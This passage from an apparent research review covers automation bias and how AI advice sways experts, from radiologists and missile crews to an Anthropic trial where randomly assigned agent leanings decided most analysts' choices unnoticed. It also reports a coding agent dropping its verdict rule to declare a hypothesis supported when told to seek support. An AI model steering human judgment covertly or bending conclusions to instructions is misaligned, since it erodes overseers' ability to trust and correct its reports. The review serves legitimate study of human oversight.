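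These reversals happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, so time pressure did not make them more frequent. The mean error in those cases was larger with the countdown, 28 percentage points rather than 19, but this is only suggestive because there were so few cases and Rosbach and colleagues did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that experts relied more on the AI under time pressure. Their average reliance, on a measure similar to the weight of advice, rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference.

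Radiologists followed wrong advice much more often in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%. The results for wrong suggestions are not comparable with the pathologists' 7%, because they cover only cases where the advice was wrong. It would also be unusual for a tool to be right ten times in a row and then wrong 30% of the time, so the study is better evidence of how strongly advice can sway radiologists than of how often it will.

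Doctors now also take advice from chatbots, which can present a wrong diagnosis in fluent and plausible prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received suggestions without errors, while the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group with the flawed suggestions scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning.

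The trial shows that letting doctors choose whether to consult an AI does not protect them from its mistakes. It does not show how much worse they did than doctors working alone, because the comparison group received good advice. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice. The trial also cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. GPT-4o is well behind current models, whose rarer errors may be harder for doctors to catch.

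### Workload, expertise and accountability

Having other tasks to do at the same time is among the best-supported causes of missed errors. Parasuraman and colleagues showed this directly by giving people the same monitoring task with and without other tasks. But Rosbach and colleagues cite research that found automation bias even in people with only one task, possibly because checking the machine's output was so complex. For example, a lawyer with no other work may still not verify every citation in a long brief.

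The evidence on time pressure is more mixed. Time pressure increased the pathologists' reliance on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study with the same result and another in which people relied on automation less when time was short. A countdown is also a poor imitation of the pressure in a hospital, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

Expertise offers only partial protection. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, yet still got more than half of those cases wrong. The pathologists with more years in the field moved less towards the AI's predictions, whether or not those predictions were good. Experts who were confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were confident when working with it relied on it more. A confident overseer may therefore have good grounds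 for an opinion, or may simply have adopted the AI's prediction.

Studies have produced conflicting results on whether making people accountable helps them catch a machine's mistakes. Mosier and colleagues told pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. In 2000 the same research group reported that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Professional pilots presumably feel responsible for the aircraft already, so an experimenter's instruction may add little.

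Skitka's report to NASA describes a test of three further remedies, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. A second crew member, whose duties included monitoring the same instruments, did not reduce either kind of error. Neither did adding the word "Verify" to every automated instruction. Training helped only when it explained the errors people tend to make. Students with ordinary training made 3.8 commission errors out of a possible six, while those who had learned about omission and commission errors made 2.6. Telling students that they must verify every instruction, without explaining these errors, made no reliable difference.

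That result suggests that training can reduce commission errors by about a third, which qualifies a conclusion of Parasuraman and Manzey's review, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. A more recent experiment also supports warnings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of the people who had been warned later reported noticing errors in the AI's results, compared with 82% of those who had not. But no training in Skitka's experiment reduced omission errors. This limit matters for the EU's AI Act, which asks that overseers of high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness gives them a reason to doubt an instruction on the screen, but no hint of where to look when the system fails to report a problem.

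### More than too much trust

The students in the flight simulator followed most of their monitor's wrong instructions, even though they underestimated its reliability. They guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they were similarly pessimistic about its instructions. Too much trust in machines, a common explanation of automation bias, doesn't fully explain their errors. Trust still played some part, because students who thought the monitor gave more wrong instructions made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44).

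In a 2025 review of 35 studies, published in *AI & Society*, Romeo and Conti also dispute that excessive trust is the whole cause. They add people's knowledge of AI, their professional expertise, the effort of verifying an output and the complexity of the accompanying explanations. These additions are plausible, and the effort of verification fits the single-task findings well. But a list of factors does not show how much each one contributes, which an organisation needs to know when deciding whether to pay for training or for more reviewers.

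Most of these experiments did not compare wrong advice from a machine with the same advice from a human. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made this comparison with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which they could change. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2, so the suggested mark was always wrong. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from a human colleague or from an AI system. They also listed which of the student's five answers were right, so a fair mark was easy to work out.

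When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points away from the fair mark on average. Labelling the mark as AI-generated increased that distance by 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference. So whether people defer more to AI can depend on the direction of the error.

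The suggested mark was three points too low, and teachers left almost half of that error in place even when they believed a colleague had suggested the mark. Labelling the suggestion as an AI's added comparatively little to the remaining error. Much of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees, whoever supplied it. The pathologists gave the AI's prediction nearly as much weight as their own earlier estimate, but they might have given a colleague's estimate the same weight.

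Goulas and colleagues attribute the difference in the harsh case mainly to teachers' belief in the AI's ability. The evidence for this is weak, because they asked about ability after the teachers had given their marks, and on average the teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague. The main result is better supported, though it comes from one decision per teacher in an online survey with no real student affected. Divided attention does not easily explain it, since the teachers had a single short task and the correct answers in front of them. Some people miss a machine's mistake because they never check its work, while others check, see a discrepancy and correct only part of it.

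### Two armed services with similar machines

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS show how much an organisation can influence whether people miss a machine's mistakes, even when the technology is nearly the same. Both systems track incoming aircraft and missiles with radar and can classify them as friendly, unknown or hostile. Operators of either system can identify aircraft and missiles by hand, let the system pick out threats for them to engage, or let it fire by itself unless someone stops it.

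Kahn and colleagues found that Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The reason was that a ballistic missile leaves operators very little time to decide. But critics said that the training relied more on rote drills than on judgment, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews further reason to trust it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents Patriot was not in automatic mode. The operators formally had the final say, but they made commission errors by confirming engagements on tracks that the system had misidentified.

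The Navy gave its people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar track on an AEGIS ship, and they can do so by hand even in an autonomous mode. A training manual from 1991 warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might malfunction. Yet in 1988 the AEGIS cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly shown the crew a civilian aircraft that was climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the same time, reported a military aircraft that was descending.

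This comparison is limited evidence of cause and effect. It rests on a few accidents 15 years apart, in different wars and against different threats. The Navy manual also appeared three years after the airliner was shot down, so its scepticism may partly be a response to that accident. The Patriot cases more firmly support the narrower conclusion that requiring a person to confirm each engagement provided no protection when training, default settings and past experience all encouraged that person to approve quickly.

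## How AI advice settles expert judgement calls

An inquiry can establish that a missile crew was wrong to confirm a strike on a friendly aircraft, but other expert decisions have more than one defensible answer. Two competent statisticians, for example, may disagree about how to measure a programme's success without either being wrong. The usual measures of appropriate reliance do not apply to such decisions.

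Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that experts in a randomised trial mostly chose the option their AI agent favoured, even though a coin flip had determined which option that was. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used the trial to test a common assumption, described in its *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

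### A coin flip behind the advice

The 50 participants practised *causal inference*, the estimation of cause and effect from data. Each spent about an hour analysing synthetic data for an invented farming cooperative, using the coding agent Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the cooperative's farms had joined an advisory service, and the participant had to recommend whether to extend or end it. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), the board wanted productivity to rise by about 3% to 4% but had not defined productivity.

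Participants therefore had four analytical decisions to make before the recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Difference-in-differences | Levels adjustment |
| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
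| How to weight farms | Equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

Difference-in-differences compares how much the enrolled farms changed after joining with how much the other farms changed over the same period. Levels adjustment compares the two groups' productivity directly, after correcting for known differences between them.

Choices like these can decide the outcome. Suppose the service raises a farm's yield by 6% and its operating costs by 4%. Yield per hectare rises by 6%, which passes the board's test, but an equally correct calculation of yield per unit of cost gives a rise of only 1.9% (1.06 ÷ 1.04), which fails it.

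For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent was instructed to argue for. Participants did not know that the agent had been assigned a side. The agent had to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. In ordinary use, an analyst and an agent may agree because both have recognised the better option. The coin flip rules out that explanation because it was unrelated to the merits of the options and to what the participant already thought.

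### What changed and what may not have

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent leaned towards 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored it. They chose the other option 14% of the time, so the agent's lean raised the probability of choosing an option by 72 percentage points (86 − 14). If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip that set its lean determined about 72% of the choices, and participants would have made the other 28% the same way whichever side the agent took.

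The effect on the final recommendation was much less certain. An agent that leaned towards a policy raised the share of participants recommending it by 17 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). Each participant made only one recommendation, so this estimate is based on a quarter as many decisions as the estimate for the analytical choices. A rough calculation from the *p*-value gives a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 35 points, so there could be no effect or a large one.

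The agent may have influenced recommendations mainly through the four earlier analytical decisions. The researchers could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the service using only which way the agent had leaned on those decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the registered tests, but the mechanism is simple, since someone who accepts a measure showing a 2% benefit has little reason to recommend a service that needed to deliver 3%.

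The trial also tested whether the agent's lean made people recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, which is closer to the usual idea of a mistake. The lean raised that risk by 23 points, but the increase was again not significant (*p* = 0.110). The evidence is therefore strong that the agent changed how people did the analysis, but only suggestive that it made them disregard their own findings.

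The German news site KIberblick, in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), notes that Anthropic's researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan beforehand stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. Registering late weakens that protection, though choosing among reasonable ways to count would be hard-pressed to produce a 72-point effect. The delay matters more for borderline results.

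The task probably made participants easier to influence than they would be in their own jobs. They knew the statistical methods but were new to agriculture, and their choices had no consequences for real farmers. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The agent was also told to take a side, whereas an ordinary agent might offer a more balanced comparison. Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report. But with only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between novices and veterans.

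### Good arguments or deference?

A participant who followed the agent may have weighed its argument and found it convincing, or may have let the agent decide. Some evidence suggests they deferred. On 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent also rarely explained why a competent expert might choose the other option, so participants often had no opposing argument to weigh unless they thought of one themselves.

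When participants later explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. The arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have gone along with the agent without much thought and repeated its arguments when asked for a reason.

Participants who had already taken a side are more informative. When the agent disagreed with them, they switched 60% of the time, 53 points more often than when it agreed, so the agent did more than supply opinions to people who had none. But it presented a contrary opinion and a new argument together, and either could have prompted the switch. The 60% also presumably comes from only a few dozen cases, because the agent spoke first on 77% of all decisions.

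The trial would need more groups to separate persuasion from deference. In one, the agent could state its preference without giving reasons. If people followed it almost as often as when it gave reasons, persuasion would explain little. In another, the agent could give the best case for both options before stating its preference, which would show how much people's choices depended on hearing only one side. The researchers could also attribute the same arguments to a human colleague, as Goulas and colleagues did with suggested marks in their experiment on Greek teachers. Without that comparison, the trial shows that a one-sided adviser has great influence, but it doesn't show that an AI adviser has more influence than a human one.

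Some would deny that following the agent was a failure. Both options were defensible, so the choice did not make the analysis wrong. People new to agriculture could also reasonably assume that the agent's preference reflected something about the problem, since they had no way to know that a coin flip had decided it in this trial.

Working without the agent also seems to have had drawbacks. IT之家 reports serious flaws in the method or code of 55% of the analyses done without AI, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Only 11 people worked without AI, so 55% is six people. According to 新智元, the 11 had chosen to work without it, so they may have differed from the rest in skill or in how they worked. The gap is still large enough that an organisation worried about the agent's influence shouldn't assume that removing the agent would improve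 the analyses.

The case for calling it a failure rests on what the cooperative needed from its analyst. Whether to count yield per hectare or per unit of cost depends partly on whether land or money is scarcer, and on what the members want. The board would presumably like to know that its decision depended on this choice, but it would not learn this from a report with one estimate and a fluent justification, even if every line of code was correct. KIberblick observes that a reviewer who looks only for errors will not find this kind of influence.

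An analyst can deal with much of the problem by running the analysis both ways and telling the board which choice changes the answer. They don't need to work out whether the agent persuaded them. Turner proposes standing instructions that make the agent state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Herdağdelen and colleagues also suggest that agents ask for the expert's view before giving their own. Nobody has yet repeated the trial with these changes, so how much they would reduce the 72-point effect is unknown.

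### Influence that people leave out of their explanations

Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their explanations. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who followed the assigned lean every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

KIberblick compares the agent's influence to anchoring, which may also have kept the Greek teachers close to the suggested marks. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. The participants then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although everyone could see that the number came from a wheel.

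Professional experience doesn't reliably prevent anchoring. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents valued property after seeing a listing price that the researchers had manipulated. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, yet the listing price influenced them as much as it influenced undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgment.

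The comparison with anchoring is imperfect, because people can't settle partway between two statistical methods as they can between two prices. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler's 1997 account of anchoring fits the trial better. They proposed that considering an anchor brings to mind facts consistent with it. Similarly, someone who has just heard why cost matters may think of more reasons to measure cost and, because those reasons come easily, believe they reached the conclusion independently.

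People may fail to notice the influence of AI advice because they have little direct access to the causes of their own choices, as Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). When asked for a reason, people often give one that sounds plausible for a choice of that kind. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Forty per cent preferred the pair on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their preference, and almost all denied its influence when asked directly.

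The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion was too sweeping and hard to disprove as stated, and that people may sometimes report their reasons correctly. The narrower claim that a sincere explanation can leave out a real cause is enough to account for what happened in Anthropic's trial.

Experiments on *choice blindness* show that people will even explain choices they never made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified their supposed choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. Hall and colleagues later used a trick questionnaire to reverse people's answers to moral questions, and 69% of participants missed at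 least one of two reversals. Many then argued for the opposite of their original answers.

Anthropic's participants mostly knew what they had chosen, so they weren't choice-blind in this sense. They may have been unaware of the agent's part in the choice, which is closer to the case of the stockings. But leaving the agent out of their justifications may just be professional habit, since analysts normally justify a method with a statistical reason, not the name of the colleague who suggested it. The ownership ratings are better evidence, but nearly half of participants did not rate the recommendation as more their own. A stronger test would ask participants what they would have chosen if the agent had argued for the other side, and compare their answers with the choices of participants whose agent did argue for it.

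A disclosure rule that relies on experts to describe how AI influenced them would have recorded little of what happened here. The agent's messages and a comparison across coin flips revealed the influence. An organisation can keep the messages, but it can rarely make that kind of comparison.

### Many analysts with the same adviser

In the trial, the coin flips spread the agents' preferences evenly across the options. Ordinary agents' preferences are not randomised this way. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

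Agents that share the same preferences could make a profession's analyses much more alike. If analysts were split evenly and independently on the four analytical decisions, any particular combination of choices would appear in 1 of 16 analyses, or about 6%. If every analyst instead had an agent that favoured the same four options, and followed it 86% of the time on each, the favoured combination would appear in about 55% of analyses (0.86⁴). This assumes that an agent's ordinary preferences influence people as much as the assigned ones did, which the trial didn't test.

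Agreement between analysts then becomes weaker evidence. If the correlation between any two analysts' errors is *r*, the average of *n* analysts is as informative as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten analysts are as informative as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that above two. A reader of ten matching reports might easily mistake them for ten separate confirmations.

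Researchers disagree about whether agents make research more uniform. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had agents study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each did the whole analysis 20 times without human help. The agents did not settle on one method. Codex matched the diversity of a sample of 20 human teams, while Claude Code ran an average of 53 statistical models per attempt, compared with the humans' 16. In all three groups, most estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

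This is evidence against the simplest fear, that everyone who uses an agent will receive the same analysis. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the 91% figure, because the many-analyst study let agents explore an open question and report many models, while the trial offered two options at each step. An agent could try dozens of methods and still consistently favour one when it has to choose.

Alizadeh and colleagues did find that both agents' estimates differed from the humans' in the same direction when the outcome was a single scale combining several questions about social policy. This is probably because the agents built the scale from a more uniform set of questions, whereas human teams chose theirs according to different theories. If so, checking Claude's work with Codex would not have exposed their shared assumption.

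Instructions had a larger effect on Claude Code's conclusions. When the researchers told it to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates barely changed. Claude Code had mostly dropped the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, such as requiring four out of six to be negative and significant. By contrast, giving the agents an anti-immigration point of view changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. A similar instruction in a template that a whole department uses could therefore bias every report's conclusion while barely changing the estimates.

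Herdağdelen and colleagues extend the concern to research on AI safety. Suppose several teams assessing whether a new model is dangerous all use the same agent to decide which tests count and how to weigh ambiguous results. Their reports might agree because the model is safe, or because the agent made the same judgment call for every team. To tell which, at least one team would have to make those decisions without the agent, or run the analysis using the alternatives it argued against.

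## What explanations and confidence statements do to reliance

The agent in Anthropic's trial argued for the options it favoured, and the experts mostly went along with it. Designers have long hoped that explanations would instead help people notice when a system's reasons are bad and reject its answer. This hope motivates much of *explainable AI*, the field that develops ways to show people what a system's output is based on.

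In early experiments, people made better decisions when the AI explained itself, but this doesn't show that the explanations helped them learn when it was wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was more accurate than the people. In a nutrition task, for example, people alone were right 46% of the time, the AI alone 75% and the two together 74%. In such a task, anything that makes people follow the AI more often will raise their score.

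### A fairer test of explanations

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI did about equally well. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers, of whom about 100 per condition passed the screening. Participants saw the right answer after each question. On the reviews, they earned an extra bonus only for scores above 90%, so copying the AI would not earn it.

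Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases. For the logic questions, it was a one- or two-sentence argument that a researcher had written.

On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89% right, and those who also saw an explanation of that answer got 88%. Adding explanations to the answer and confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

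An average score can hide this kind of change. The AI got 42 of the 50 reviews right and 8 wrong. If an explanation made people 2 percentage points more likely to accept the right answers and 10 points more likely to accept the wrong ones, they would on average gain 0.84 correct decisions and lose 0.80. Their score would barely change, but they would catch fewer of the AI's errors.

The book reviews were an exception, since explanations there improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these mistakes and so learned to discount the AI. In a sample of comments, 30% of book-review participants said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the logic questions.

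The researchers also tried an adaptive explanation, which added reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve, perhaps because someone can doubt an answer without knowing the right one. For the beer reviews, 70% of people found the AI's help useful when a person had written the adaptive explanations, compared with 57% when they saw only the confidence score. They were not significantly more accurate, however, so satisfaction ratings would have been a poor guide to accuracy.

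### When is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations fail when they do not make the AI's answer any easier to check. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, though not necessarily consciously. They put this in words, but it can be written as an inequality. A person checks when

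*p* × *d* × *V* > *C*

where *p* is how likely the person thinks it is that the AI is wrong, *d* is the share of errors a check would catch, *V* is the value of catching one, and *C* is the cost of the cheapest check available. Without an explanation, the cheapest check is often to do the whole task oneself.

Suppose a mistake costs £5, the AI is wrong one time in five, and a check catches every error. Each check is worth 0.2 × £5 = £1, so a person who values their time at 20p a minute will spend up to five minutes on it.

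| Situation | Value of checking | Cost of cheapest check | Does the person check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task takes 2 minutes, no explanation | £1.00 | £0.40 | Yes |
| Task takes 10 minutes, no explanation | £1.00 | £2.00 | No |
| Same task, explanation takes 2 minutes to check | £1.00 | £0.40 | Yes |
| Same task, explanation takes 9 minutes to check | £1.00 | £1.80 | No |
| Same task, no explanation, a mistake costs £50 | £10.00 | £2.00 | Yes |
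| Same task, 2-minute explanation, AI wrong one time in 50 | £0.10 | £0.40 | No |

The explanation makes a difference only when the task is laborious and the explanation is quick to check. The last row gives one reason reviewers may check less as a model improves, unless the stakes rise or checking becomes even easier.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested the correct exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a path drawn on the maze, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

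The drawn path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but not in the small or medium ones, although the researchers had expected an effect in the medium ones too. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow and worked no better than no explanation. Overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. Nobody accepted a wrong answer in a version where the path turned blue after crossing a wall, though only 15 people saw it.

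These results are good evidence that overreliance depends on effort and reward, but weaker evidence about ordinary explanations. A path through a maze is close to a proof, because anyone who follows it to the end knows whether the answer is right. Someone who sees "refreshing" highlighted in a beer review still has to read the review to check the answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues use their account to explain why Bansal's explanations did not help. They argue that judging a review was so easy (it took about 17 seconds) that an explanation saved little effort, while the explanations for the logic questions were too hard to follow. Consistent with this, only 2% of the logic participants whose comments were analysed mentioned using the explanations to check the AI. But researchers could explain almost any failure by calling the task too easy or the explanation too difficult, unless they measure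 beforehand how much effort checking takes.

The account also predicts that an explanation which doesn't make checking easier will leave overreliance unchanged, but Bansal and colleagues found that overreliance rose on two tasks. The inequality is consistent with this if explanations also affect *p*. A plausible argument makes an error seem less likely, so the person sees less reason to check. An explanation can therefore reduce both the effort of checking and the apparent need for it, and its effect on overreliance depends on which it reduces more. The maze path mostly reduced the effort, whereas a fluent paragraph may mostly reduce the apparent need.

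### Explanations and sources from chatbots

Chatbots usually add supporting details to an answer without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues stress in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) that these details are meant to support the answer and do not necessarily describe how the model reached it. In a preliminary study with 16 people, many took ChatGPT's details as an at least partly accurate account of how it reached its answers.

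In the main experiment, 308 people answered hard yes-or-no questions with help from an AI called "Theta". Its responses came from ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity, both running GPT-4o, and the researchers made half of them wrong. Each response gave an answer alone, or added an explanation, three links to sources, or both. The first two columns of figures below show how often people accepted Theta's answer. The last two show the share of all questions people would get right if Theta were right 50% of the time, as in the experiment, or 90% of the time, assuming they behaved the same way.

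| What people saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Score if AI is 50% accurate | Score if AI is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations again increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and, if anything, more likely to accept right ones. The best design depends on how accurate the AI is. At 50% accuracy, sources without an explanation give the best score. At 90%, sources with an explanation do better, because people have many more right answers to accept than wrong ones to reject. A designer who cares mainly about rare, serious errors might still prefer sources alone.

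Participants accepted wrong answers so often partly because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer. On these questions, the wrong answer often seemed more plausible than the right one. The comparison between displays is therefore more informative than the absolute acceptance figures.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and some said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. When the answer they were given was wrong, people who clicked reached the right one 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. People who click may be more careful in general, so clicking may not explain the whole difference. The sources were also real and mostly accurate. Irrelevant or invented sources could make an answer seem more credible without helping anyone find the error.

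Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put just under half of them in Brazil. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions happened to occur in particular questions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. The effort of checking does not easily explain the 70%, since comparing two numbers in the same paragraph takes seconds. Many people probably did not read closely enough to notice there was anything to check.

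### Saying "I'm not sure"

A confidence score can show people which answers to check. In Bansal's experiment, the AI made seven errors on the 25 reviews it was less confident about and one on the other 25. A person who checked only those first 25 would have looked at seven of the eight errors. If each mistake costs £5, as in the earlier example, and checking catches every error, then checking a review is worth an average of £1.40 in the first group and 20p in the second.

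Chatbots usually express confidence in words rather than numbers, and small changes in wording can have large effects on reliance. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the percentages in the paper's list are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. Small differences between similar phrases therefore mean little, but the difference between doubt and certainty is too large to dismiss.

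Hedges have much weaker effects when people can see a full answer and look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, and half of those answers were wrong. Half of the answers expressed doubt in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonally for another ("It's not clear, but..."). The third group saw no expressions of doubt, and a fourth had no AI. Everyone could search the internet.

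| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt ("I'm not sure") significantly reduced agreement and improved accuracy compared with no doubt, while impersonal doubt ("It's not clear") had smaller effects that were not significant. The two doubt groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results do not establish that first-person doubt works better. Within each group, adding doubt to an answer reduced agreement more when the doubt was impersonal (from 85% to 71%) than when it was in the first person (from 80% to 73%).

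Seeing an AI express doubt in the first person may have made people warier of it in general. When the AI gave a wrong answer without expressing doubt, people who had seen it express doubt elsewhere still answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% for those who never saw doubt. The people who saw doubt were also less willing to use the system again, so a company that wants to keep its users has a reason not to adopt such phrases.

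The researchers added doubt at random, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. It still helped, probably because it prompted people to check. People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the answers with added doubt and 23% of the others. Without a way to check, the doubt might have made them reject more answers, both right and wrong.

Random doubt also does more harm when the AI is usually right. In the first-person group, doubt raised people's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points on questions the AI got wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points on those it got right. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people reacted the same way, expressing doubt on 100 answers would lead people to give 0.8 more correct answers where the AI was wrong and 2.7 fewer where it was right. These figures come from an exploratory analysis, so their exact values are uncertain,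 but an accurate model clearly needs to express doubt selectively.

### What readers infer from fluent and longer answers

Selective doubt requires a model that can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish two parts of this ability. *Calibration* means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Discrimination* means that confidence is higher for successes than for failures. As with a user's trust, good calibration alone doesn't help anyone find the failures. After testing 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues say that predictability, which combines the two, needs urgent work.

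A model may have useful information about its own errors that its explanations don't convey. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared the probability a model assigned to its answer with readers' estimates of how likely the answer was to be right. Readers of the model's ordinary explanations overestimated its accuracy, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's probabilities did.

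Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. In terms of the inequality, length lowers *p* and may also raise *C*, since there is more to read, and both changes make checking less likely. But Steyvers and colleagues asked readers to estimate accuracy, not to make decisions with consequences, so the experiment shows an effect on trust and only suggests one on reliance.

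When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the model had not improved. This is one of the clearest cases in which changing what people see adds a benefit that work on the model alone would not provide, though the benefit depends on the model's probabilities being informative.

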